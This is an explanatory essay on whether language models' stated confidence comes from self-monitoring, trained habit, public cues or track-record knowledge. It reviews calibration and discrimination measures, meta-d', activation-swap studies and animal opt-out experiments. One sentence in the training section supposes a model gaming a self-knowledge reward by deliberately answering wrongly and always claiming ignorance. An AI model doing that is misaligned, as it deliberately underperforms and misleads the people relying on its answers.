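# Testing whether an AI system's confidence reports reflect self-monitoring or trained habit

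## What a confidence report is and what could produce it

A confidence report is anything an AI system says or does that expresses how likely its answer is to be right, such as giving a percentage, hedging with "I think", or refusing to answer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give these reports readily, and people use them to decide which answers to check. Much of the research compares the reports with the accuracy of the answers, which is a separate question from what a report depends on when the model gives it. The model may be using a signal in its own current state or repeating a way of speaking that training rewarded, and the words can be identical in both cases.

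*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) uses trivia questions such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" Suppose a model correctly answers "Chicago" and adds that it is about 60% sure. At least four processes could produce that figure.

The 60% could be a habit of speech. Training may have taught the model to give middling percentages with short answers about actors, or whenever it is asked for a percentage, so that it would print 60% whichever city it had named. A trained-in habit, as the term is used here, is a pattern of confident or hedged output that goes with a kind of input, whatever the system's present state.

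The figure could also be an estimate from public cues, which are features of the question that any observer could use to judge its difficulty. Soul was a moderately famous television actor, and people tend to forget birthplaces. Someone who had never used the model could arrive at 60% from those facts. The idea comes from research on animals, where Hampton (2009), in *Focusing the uncertainty*, distinguished metacognition based on publicly observable stimuli from metacognition based on private states.

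Or the model could have track-record knowledge, a stored estimate of how often it answers similar questions correctly. If it gets six in ten actors' birthplaces right, 60% is a sensible confidence to report for any of them. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes a model that is strong in science and weak in history, so that the topic alone predicts many of its errors. The paper classes this as information about the question. That is only partly right, because the question reveals its topic but not the model's weakness in history.

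The last possible source of the report is the model's internal state as it processes the question. Chicago may have had only a narrow lead over other cities, and the reported confidence may depend on the size of that lead. An internal state that varies with how likely the answer is to be right is a confidence signal, and a model is self-monitoring when it bases its report on such a signal about its present answer.

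Asking a second question, about an equally famous actor of the same period whose birthplace the model has learned thoroughly, helps distinguish these explanations. Habit, public cues and track record would all give 60% again, and only self-monitoring would give a higher number. Real reports may well mix the four (a model could start from its track record and adjust), which is one reason the experiments are hard to interpret.

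### Where each process could enter in training

A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run the network over a huge body of text and adjust the weights so that it better predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Post-training then shapes how the network answers and behaves. For the openly documented OLMo models, post-training has three steps: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, and reinforcement learning that rewards answers that pass a check. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) examines each step separately.

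Pretraining text contains many hedged statements, such as "I think it was Chicago," that record the writer's doubt. A network that predicts such sentences well has learned when human writers hedge, which is enough to produce a habit of hedging. It has probably also learned to use public cues fairly well, such as the obscurity of a topic, because people hedge more about obscure things. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier work which concluded that models' stated confidence imitates language use in the training text and does not reflect the uncertainty of the answer.

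Post-training can make a model sound more or less confident. Citing earlier research, Steyvers and Peters (2025) suggest in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that models seldom express uncertainty because the human preferences used in training are biased against answers that contain it. A developer could just as easily reward hedging. If the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, either kind of training teaches the model only a manner of speaking.

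Developers can also train confidence directly. The same survey mentions a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that researchers fine-tuned to state confidence figures such as "61%". Park and colleagues ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate context, ask whether it knows the answer. A right answer with a "yes" earns 2 points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earns 0, and a "no" earns 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The reward includes correctness because a model rewarded only for the match between its two replies could answer wrongly on purpose and always say it doesn't know.

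Even with a reward designed this carefully, a model can earn points by any method that predicts well, including using public cues, knowledge of its track record or a confidence signal. Researchers cannot tell from the score which of these the training strengthened.

Xia and colleagues tried to trace stated confidence to its sources in the training data. For each test answer, they retrieved ten training documents resembling the question and answer, and ten resembling the request for confidence and the figure given. They estimated which set had more influence on the stated confidence from how each document would change the model's error. A ratio above 1 means that documents about the subject more often had the greater influence. OLMo2-7B scored 1.42 and the larger OLMo2-13B scored 0.78, so the larger model seemed to rely more on generic text about confidence.

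This is suggestive, but I would not put much weight on it.

The ratio barely changes when the stated figure is left out of the calculation (1.41 and 0.75). Xia and colleagues treat this as robustness, but it could equally mean that the ratio reflects the question and the prompt more than whatever produced the figure. Documents about the subject could also support either a public-cue estimate or a reading of the model's state.

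Stronger evidence of habit comes from cases where a model's report doesn't match its state. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares verbal confidence, the confidence a model states on request, with the probabilities the model assigns to its answer tokens. Across five models, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probabilities. In the worst failures, the models reported high confidence even though accuracy was low and probability was spread over several answers. The models the paper names include Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini, which are small by current standards, so the gap may not be as large in larger models.

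A model can contain a usable confidence signal even when its verbal confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes separated right from wrong answers at 0.6 to 0.8, on the same items where verbal confidence was near chance. Finding a signal inside a model therefore does not establish that its reports use it. Seo and colleagues point out that the same activations carry information about the question's topic and format, so not everything a probe picks up is a confidence signal in the strict sense.

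### Why "learned or innate" is the wrong contrast

Training sets all of a neural network's weights, including any that carry a confidence signal to the output. Self-monitoring in such a network would therefore be a product of training, just as habit is, so the two can't be distinguished by whether training produced them.

The contrast between self-monitoring and trained habit is doubtful for people too. In *Knowing Ourselves Together*, Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020) argue that people learn much of their explicit metacognition from others. One example is fluency, the felt ease of processing a sentence, which people usually take as a sign that the sentence is true. When experimenters gave participants false statements that were easy to process and true ones that were hard, the participants began to take ease as a sign of falsity. They were still reading an internal signal, but had learned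 to interpret it differently. Training could likewise teach a network which confidence figure to attach to a signal it already has, and its reports would then be both trained and based on self-monitoring.

Two tests could help distinguish self-monitoring from habit. The first changes the model's internal state while holding the question fixed, which should change a self-monitored report but not a habitual one. The second changes the question's length or apparent topic while holding the confidence signal fixed, which should change a report based on habit or public cues but not a self-monitored one. The second test is harder to run cleanly because any change in wording also changes the model's internal state.

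Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, ran a version of the first test in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They copied the activations at the position just after the answer from one trial into another, leaving the second trial's question and answer unchanged. Activations from a low-confidence trial lowered the reported confidence on a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Because any swap disturbs the model, they also swapped activations between trials of similar confidence as a baseline, and the directional shifts exceeded it.

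So the report depends on an internal state that researchers can move from one trial to another. Self-monitoring requires a large part of this, but not only this. A network might condense public cues or its track record into an internal estimate and base its report on that, and swapping the estimate would shift the report in the same way. Researchers still need evidence that the transplanted state tracks the present answer's chance of being right more closely than an estimate based on the question alone could.

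### Monitoring, control and two accounts of confidence

Metacognition is usually defined as cognition about cognition, although the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* notes that researchers still dispute where it begins. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, introduced the field's standard scheme. An object-level does the work, such as remembering a name, and a meta-level holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back. For example, a student is monitoring when she senses that she hasn't learned a chapter, and exercising control when she rereads it.

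A model can use confidence to control its behaviour without reporting it in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) concludes that internal confidence signals drive Gemma 3 27B's decisions to abstain from answering. The activations it examined separated right from wrong answers only modestly, at 0.59 on the probe scale above, so a signal can steer behaviour even when it predicts correctness poorly.

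Nelson and Narens also set a rule that suits language models well. Under this rule, researchers treat introspective reports, including their distortions, as data to be explained, and never assume that the reports directly reveal the process behind them.

Two accounts describe how a system might compute confidence. On a first-order account, the signal that produced the answer also supplies the confidence. On a second-order account, a separate evaluation of the answer supplies it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, work both out for a choice between left and right. Code the true direction as −1 or +1. The decider receives evidence X, which is the true direction plus normally distributed noise of variance σ², and chooses "right" if X is above zero. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, the first-order account gives

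confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X| / σ²))

With σ = 1 and X = 0.2, confidence is 60%. Weaker evidence lowers confidence towards 50% but never below it, because evidence favouring the other side would also have changed the choice. Such a system can therefore report that it is unsure, but not that it has probably just made a mistake.

The second-order model adds another sample of evidence and treats the choice as a clue, much as one person might judge another's decision. Suppose the noise in the two samples is independent, σ is 1 for both, the choice was "right" and the second sample is −1. Based on that sample alone, the chance that "right" is correct is 12%. But a decider with this much noise is correct 84% of the time, so the choice is evidence for "right". Combining the two gives a confidence of 42%, which means the system now rates its choice as more likely wrong than correct.

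Detecting an error does not by itself prove a second-order process. Fleming and Daw describe an intermediate model in which evidence keeps accumulating after the choice, and confidence in that choice can also fall below 50%. Language models could work this way, since they process their own answer as further input once they have written it. Kumaran and colleagues equate the first-order account of these models with a readout of token probabilities, and the second-order account with a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. They favour the richer evaluation because the internal states they studied explain variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not. This is evidence against a simple readout of token probabilities, but other first-order signals remain possible.

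### Which claims need which process

A developer who wants warnings that users can act on may not need self-monitoring. Public cues are enough, at least until the kinds of questions change. Seo and colleagues found that predictors relying on question-side shortcuts fail to generalise to new kinds of data.

A model has privileged access when its report draws on information about itself that an observer of the input lacks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model that predicts its own behaviour by running through the same computation has privileged access without representing anything about that computation. Stored self-knowledge can also qualify, so a model may pass a test of privileged access by using knowledge of its track record, without reading its present state. Self-monitoring,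 as the term is used here, therefore requires both privileged access and dependence on the present state, and a first-order readout of that state is enough.

Stronger claims, such as that a model evaluates its answers or represents one of them as a guess, require a second-order process. Singh and colleagues reserve the term "metacognitive monitoring" for this level. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an internal state passes a threshold. The rule could be highly reliable and still represent nothing about the state as such. Accuracy cannot distinguish this rule from a genuine monitor, so researchers need experiments in which the two would produce different results and, ultimately, evidence about the model's internal organisation.

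None of these tests settles whether a system is conscious. *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness* (Shea and Heyes, 2009) calls even the hypothesis that animals are conscious "notoriously resistant to direct empirical test."

| Kind of evidence | Rival process it is meant to exclude |
|---|---|
| Confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones | A habit of giving the same confidence to everything |
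| The system declines hard trials when declining pays | A habit confined to words |
| A confidence response carries over to a new task without further training | A response tied to the inputs used in training |
| The system predicts its own errors better than an outside predictor that sees the question | An estimate from public cues |
| The system outdoes a predictor that also has its past results | Track-record knowledge |
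| The report moves when researchers change the internal signal and leave the question alone | A habit that follows the question whatever the internal signal |
| Results fit a separate evaluation and not a direct readout | A first-order process |

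## What calibration and discrimination scores can show

Researchers compare confidence reports with the accuracy of the answers to score two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

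### Expected calibration error and AUROC

The usual calibration score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort N answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Zero is perfect, and 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

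A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero without being able to tell which of its answers are right. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, compares this to a weather forecaster who announces the average yearly chance of rain every day. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines two models. One is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, so its ECE is zero. The other is right 80% of the time and reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16, but a user could identify every mistake from its reports.

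AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Researchers draw the ROC curve by plotting, for every confidence threshold, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve is 0.5 at chance and 1 at perfect separation.

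AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so it corrects for a general tendency to sound confident or unsure. A model that took ten points off every report would keep the same score. For this reason, Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, prefer AUROC to a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy, which shifts with the overall level of confidence. Steyvers and Peters show that a poorly calibrated model can still discriminate between its correct and incorrect answers. GPT-3.5 was overconfident on multiple-choice questions but had an AUROC of 0.778.

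### A perfect score from two topics

Suppose a system answers 50 history questions with 90% accuracy and 50 chemistry questions with 50% accuracy. If it reports "90%" for every history question and "50%" for every chemistry question, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

The system gets 45 history answers right and 5 wrong, and 25 chemistry answers right and 25 wrong. Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. In 1,125 of them, the right answer is in history and the wrong one is in chemistry, so the right answer has higher confidence. In another 850, both answers are from the same topic and have equal confidence, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or about 0.74.

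That score is respectable, but a lookup table with two entries could produce it. All history questions get the same confidence, as do all chemistry questions, so the AUROC within each topic is exactly 0.5. The system may have learned how accurate it is in each subject, or training may just have attached a figure to each. A gain in AUROC after fine-tuning could also have either explanation.

A second system has the same accuracy but divides its chemistry answers into two groups. It reports "80%" on 25 of them and gets 20 right, and reports "20%" on the other 25 and gets 5 right.

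| Score | Same figure for every question in a topic | Also divides the chemistry answers |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC, all questions | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| AUROC, history only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, chemistry only | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The overall AUROCs are fairly close, and the difference between the systems only becomes obvious within chemistry. Scores within a topic are therefore more informative, though they need more data (five wrong history answers are far too few for a stable estimate). They also don't rule out the use of finer public cues. The second system might be good at inorganic chemistry and bad at organic chemistry, and again be reporting only its track record.

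### Round numbers

Models asked to state their confidence as a percentage use very little of the scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on multiple-choice knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and questions about common misconceptions. For each model, three values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

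The preference for multiples of five remained strong on a scale from 3 to 38. Only 7 of the 36 permitted values are multiples of five, but they made up 58% to 68% of reports. One model's reports fell clearly outside the permitted range 21% of the time. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' reports clustered near the top.

So the choice of figure is partly a verbal habit. The reports could still carry signal, because a model that only outputs 90 or 100 could output 100 more often when its answer is right.

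Clustering makes the scores less trustworthy. When most reports take one of two or three values, most ECE bins are nearly empty and the result depends on where the bin boundaries fall. For GPT-5.2 on the knowledge questions, the same reports gave an ECE of 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

Tied confidence reports pull AUROC towards 0.5 and hide any finer signal the model has. Dai and Wang's AUROC figures need some caution. Gemini was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those where it reported 100. Since two-thirds of its reports were 100, these figures mean its AUROC could not have been much above 0.6, but the paper gives 0.79. The counts of round numbers don't depend on the AUROC calculation.

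### What meta-d' corrects for

AUROC also tends to rise when a task gets easier, even if the system has become no better at judging itself. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses at random between two options. Any right answers are due to chance, so the person could never tell them from the wrong ones by introspection.

Psychologists developed meta-d' to adjust for this. It comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer gives one of the two answers. If the task is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative, performance is

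d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the system calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Under the theory's assumptions, d' is the distance between the average evidence from positive sentences and the average evidence from negative ones.

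The next step uses the first-order observer described earlier, whose confidence depends on how far the evidence falls from the boundary between the two choices. For an ideal observer of this kind, d' and the position of the boundary determine the whole curve of right answers against wrong answers above each confidence threshold. Researchers find the d' that would make the ideal observer's curve match the confidence reports they actually collected. That value is meta-d', and dividing it by the real d' gives metacognitive efficiency:

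efficiency = meta-d' / d'

A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence behind the choice, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it is lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives after the choice.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, and also varies the stated risk of errors. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task.

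The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.87 on the first task, 0.73 on the second and 0.77 on the third, but its ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87, so the changes in AUROC mostly reflected task difficulty. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral distinguishing speech from writing (0.80 versus 0.67), but a lower ratio (0.69 versus 0.77).

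### Where the assumptions of meta-d' fail

The method assumes a choice between two alternatives, with evidence that is normally distributed and has equal variance for both. Fleming and Lau also assume that difficulty stays roughly constant, so that changes in confidence and accuracy come from noise inside the observer.

The two-topic system shows how much that last condition matters. Suppose its 100 questions are true-or-false and it has no bias towards either answer. Its overall accuracy of 70% gives a d' of about 1.05. An ideal observer would need a d' of about 2.08 to produce the same confidence reports, so the ratio is about 2. The system therefore appears to have twice as much evidence for judging its answers as it had for choosing them, although it has only one confidence figure for each topic.

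Experimenters working with people can repeat the same faint image thousands of times, but studies of language models mostly ask many different questions once each. Some of those questions are harder than others for any reader, so some of the efficiency that Servajean and Servajean measured could come from cues in the sentences that any reader could use. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that the models genuinely monitor themselves.

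A more basic problem is that open questions, such as "Which city does David Soul come from?", have no pair of alternatives, and so no hit rate or false-alarm rate in the required sense. Researchers sometimes treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives instead. Cacioli, who used this method in an earlier version of the paper and then dropped it, explains that it calculates both d' and meta-d' from the same table of confidence against correctness, which keeps their ratio near 1 regardless of the model. The remaining differences in this ratio between models closely followed differences in the spread of their confidence on right and wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

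The choice in a four-option multiple-choice question is not between two sides of a single boundary. Servajean and Servajean accept that relabelling answers as right or wrong can extend the method to such questions, but warn that its assumptions may no longer hold.

Dai and Wang report meta-d' for both four-option and open questions. Their formula takes the z-transformed share of right answers above a confidence threshold and subtracts the same quantity for wrong answers. Fleming and Lau call this difference "type 2 d'" and advise against it, because confidence in right and wrong answers does not follow normal curves of equal width. The case for Dai and Wang's main recommendation, to ask for confidence from 0 to 20 rather than 0 to 100, is weak because it rests largely on ratios calculated from this measure (0.95 against 0.92 for GPT-5.2).

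Dayan notes, citing earlier studies, that even on suitable tasks the ratio depends somewhat on performance and on a general tendency to report high confidence.

### Measuring confidence as information

Dayan proposes a measure that needs no model of the choice. It is the amount by which hearing the confidence report reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right:

meta-I = H(correctness) − H(correctness | confidence)

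H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An even chance of being right has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. In the two-topic example, the overall accuracy of 70% gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits after a report of "90%" and 1 bit after a report of "50%", which averages 0.73 bits. The reports therefore reduce uncertainty by about 0.15 bits.

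Dividing this by the information that an ideal first-order observer with the same d' would supply gives one measure of efficiency, but it again requires a two-choice task. Dividing by H(correctness) instead gives a measure that works for any kind of question. On this second measure, the two-topic system's confidence reports remove 17% of the uncertainty about whether its answers are correct.

In an experiment that Dayan reanalyses, a person judging which way a faint striped pattern was tilted scored almost the same. The participant was right on 855 of 998 trials. High-confidence answers were right 415 times out of 420 and low-confidence answers 440 times out of 578, which comes to 0.094 bits, or 16% of the total. A very different process can thus produce a similar score, since all 998 patterns had the same contrast and the participant had no easy and hard topics to go by.

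The information measure also has weaknesses. It ignores direction, so a system that was reliably less confident when right would score as well as one that was reliably more confident when right. It also rises with the number of confidence bins, and small samples inflate it. Cacioli corrects for the inflation by shuffling the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracting the score that chance produces.

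### Signal detection applied to token probabilities

Cacioli tested four small open models on 5,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, settings that control how randomly it picks its words, for a total of 224,000 answers. The measure of confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer:

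confidence = (1/L) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

where L is the number of tokens. This gives a continuous scale and avoids the clustering of verbal confidence. At temperature 1.0 on TriviaQA, Cacioli obtained these results:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of uncertainty removed | Share removed, science and technology only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.256 |
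| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.140 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.079 |

Gemma's overall share is slightly below the two-topic system's 0.17, so it could not by itself rule out track-record knowledge. The figures within topics are better evidence. Science and technology was the weakest topic for all four models, but even there token probabilities removed some of the uncertainty, whereas giving every question in the topic the same confidence would have removed none. Broad topic is therefore not the whole explanation, although the fame or obscurity of the thing asked about still could be.

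The signal is useful whatever its source. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest token probabilities raises accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3-8B-Base and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma.

Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which less accurate models had more informative confidence. That finding came largely from the automatic grader, which often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences and so lowered the accuracy scores of wordy models. With the corrected grader, the rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. Cacioli estimates that 18% of the answers the new grader rejects are still correct, and the rate differs between models, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

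The paper defines monitoring as the ability of an internal signal to separate right answers from wrong ones, "without requiring a distinct second-order system". This avoids the dispute between first-order and second-order accounts. Cacioli also calls token probability a measure of fluency rather than a pure metacognitive signal. But the definition is looser than self-monitoring in another way, because a model could meet it even if it told every user it was 95% sure.

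## Opt-out experiments with animals and the conditioning explanation

Calibration and discrimination scores require confidence reports, but an animal cannot give a percentage. Psychologists instead let animals decline trials, usually for a small sure reward or to avoid a penalty. This choice is called an opt-out response. An animal that mainly declines the trials it would have got wrong is reporting its confidence without words. But conditioning, in which an animal learns from rewards and penalties how to respond to each stimulus, could teach it to decline the same trials.

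### The basic design

The experimenter first trains the animal on a task with two possible answers, such as pressing one lever after a short sound and another after a long one. The animal gets food for a right answer but not for a wrong one, which in many experiments also brings a time-out, a pause before the next chance of food. Trials are much harder when the sound is close to the boundary between short and long or, in a memory task, when the wait is longer.

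The experimenter then adds a third response that ends the trial and sometimes earns the animal a small amount of food. On some trials, called forced trials, this response is missing and the animal has to answer. Chosen trials are those on which the animal could have opted out but answered.

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, describe the two results that researchers usually take as evidence of metacognition. The animal opts out more often as trials get harder, and it is more accurate on trials it chose to take than on trials it was forced to take.

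More opting out on hard trials is weak evidence of self-monitoring, because an observer can usually tell from the stimulus which trials are hard. The accuracy comparison has the same problem if researchers pool easy and hard trials. Suppose half the trials are easy and half are hard, and an animal answers 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly. If it has only learned which stimuli are hard and opts out of them whenever it can, it will still score 95% on chosen trials and about 78% on forced ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing chosen and forced trials of the same difficulty.

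J. David Smith and colleagues published one of the first opt-out experiments in 1995, with a dolphin named Natua. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020) describes the task. The left paddle was correct for a tone of exactly 2100 Hz and the right paddle for anything from 1200 to 2099 Hz, so tones just under 2100 Hz were very hard to classify. A middle paddle cancelled the trial and replaced it with a low tone that Natua always got right. Natua used the middle paddle more when the tones were hard to tell apart.

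The experiment tested one animal, which benefited from opting out because the middle paddle led to an easy trial, which led to a fish.

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested memory in two male rhesus monkeys. Each trial began with a picture, followed by a delay. On two-thirds of trials, the monkey could then choose whether to take a test in which it had to pick out the picture it had seen. On the other third, it had to take the test. A right answer earned a peanut, while declining the test earned a food pellet, which the monkeys liked less. The main result, according to the review *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, was that the monkeys were more often correct on tests they had chosen to take than on forced ones.

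Hampton also varied the delay, and the monkeys declined more tests after longer waits. In this experiment, however, one of the two monkeys was no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, as Jozefowiez and colleagues point out. That monkey was probably responding to the delay itself. It usually did badly on tests after a long wait, so taking the pellet was the better choice, and the delay alone could have predicted its choices about as well as its memory could. Pigeons also generally opt out more after long delays without becoming more accurate on the tests they accept.

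Tracking elapsed time can't explain a gain in accuracy among tests that all follow the same delay. The cause must vary from trial to trial, and the strength of the monkey's memory is the obvious candidate.

### Why the choice came before the test

After the delay, but before the test pictures appeared, Hampton's monkeys had to choose whether to take the test. An animal that can already see the test pictures has more to go on, since it might recognise one at once or find itself reaching first for one and then for another. Hampton (2019) argues that when the choice comes first, memory is nearly the only thing the animal can use. It can still use the length of the delay, and perhaps also notice that it was drowsy or distracted when it saw the picture it had to remember.

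Putting the choice first also has a drawback, because it withholds evidence that the animal could legitimately use. Hampton notes that opting out improves accuracy more when the test is in view. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* (2025) compared the two timings in six male monkeys. Some of its tasks favoured working memory, which the monkey has to keep active during the delay, and others favoured familiarity, which the test pictures themselves trigger. The monkeys judged their memory accurately at both times in both kinds of task, but were most accurate in the familiarity tasks when they could see the test. Their accurate judgments during the delay support Hampton's original finding with three times as many animals.

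### How conditioning could produce both results

Comparative psychologists often apply Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one would do. Jozefowiez and colleagues therefore built a model with no metacognitive component and tested whether it could produce both results.

They fitted it to a 2007 experiment in which Foote and Crystal played rats sounds lasting between 2 and 8 seconds. One response was correct for sounds under 4 seconds and another for longer ones. Opting out always earned half as much food as a right answer, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

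In the model, the rat perceives each duration with some error. It has learned what each response pays on average when a sound seems to last a given time, and it makes the response with the highest payoff. A very simple learning rule is enough to find these averages:

new strength = old strength + rate × (payoff − old strength)

The learning rate is a small fraction. Each reward raises the strength of the response and each failure lowers it, so the strength settles near the average reward.

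If the food for a right answer is worth 1 and the half portion for opting out is worth 0.5, the rat should never opt out, because the better of its two answers is right at least half the time. Jozefowiez and colleagues account for opting out with risk aversion, the preference of many animals for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. They raise each amount of food to a power c, and c = 0.46 fits the rats' choices best. Half a reward is then worth 0.5^0.46, or about 0.73.

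When a sound seems to last about 2 seconds, "short" is right about 95% of the time, so the strength of that response settles near 0.95. This is above 0.73, so the rat answers. When a sound seems to last about 3.6 seconds, "short" is right only about 60% of the time, so its strength settles below 0.73 and the rat opts out.

The model's behaviour at each duration follows from these numbers and the fitted perceptual error, which has a standard deviation of 0.38 on a logarithmic scale. If the experimenter uses eight evenly spaced durations equally often, the simulated rat opts out whenever a sound seems to last between about 3.1 and 5.1 seconds. The table gives the figures for the four short sounds, and those for the four long sounds mirror them.

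| Actual duration | Accuracy on forced trials | Opt-out rate | Accuracy on chosen trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 97% | 11% | 99% |
| 2.4 s | 90% | 23% | 97% |
| 3.0 s | 78% | 37% | 88% |
| 3.6 s | 60% | 47% | 66% |

Both expected results appear, including better accuracy at a fixed duration on trials the rat chooses to take. Accuracy improves because the rat's error in perceiving the duration varies from trial to trial. A 3.6-second sound might seem to last 2.8 seconds on one trial, and the rat correctly answers "short". On another trial, the same sound might seem to last 4.3 seconds. The rat would have wrongly answered "long", but it opts out because 4.3 seconds is within its opt-out range.

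Real rats were more accurate on chosen trials only at the hardest durations, and they opted out of the easiest sounds more often than the model does. Jozefowiez and colleagues remark that the model shows rather better "metacognition" than the rats. The model therefore fits the rats' behavior imperfectly, but it establishes that an animal could meet both criteria without a separate process for evaluating its answers.

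Smith's group, which had run the dolphin experiment, proposed a similar model in 2008. In it, each answer is strongest for the stimulus on which the animal learned it and weakens exponentially as stimuli become less similar to that one. The opt-out response is equally strong for every stimulus because it always earns the same reward. In the middle of the range both answers are weak, so the animal opts out. Jozefowiez and colleagues consider the two models similar, but note that the 2008 model does not explain the strength of the opt-out response, whereas in their own model it follows from risk aversion.

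Smith's group concluded that experimenters should stop rewarding animals for opting out. In *Reinforcement and Metacognition* (2009), Jozefowiez and colleagues reply that such rewards need not invalidate a demonstration of metacognition, and that no animal will choose at all without suitable incentives. They give the example of a person who can win $100 for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and who should therefore always guess, even when aware of not knowing the answer.

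They are right about this, and withdrawing the food doesn't remove conditioning. Suppose opting out earns 0, a correct answer earns 1, and an error brings a time-out worth −2. Answering is then worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 on trials the animal gets right 95% of the time, and 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 on trials it gets right 60% of the time. An animal that has learned these values will still opt out of the hard trials to avoid the penalty.

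The model fit Hampton's memory task less well. In the first version, the simulated animal opted out more often as the delay grew, then less often as it grew further, which monkeys do not do. This happened because a very noisy memory often falls at one extreme or the other by chance, where it resembles a clear memory. Jozefowiez and colleagues then let the simulated animal learn separate payoffs for each delay, which corrected the problem and produced higher accuracy on tests the animal chose to take. Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the full range of delays, so this version may require that they generalised from earlier training with two delays.

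### What the models leave standing

Whether these models show that the animals don't monitor themselves depends on the version of the conditioning explanation.

In the simplest version of the conditioning explanation, a rat learns to opt out after sounds that actually last 3.6 seconds. The rat is responding to a public cue and would treat all 3.6-second sounds alike, so this version predicts no gain in accuracy at a fixed duration. The models do produce that gain, but only because their choices depend on how long the sound seemed on that trial. The distance between the perceived duration and the boundary serves as a confidence signal.

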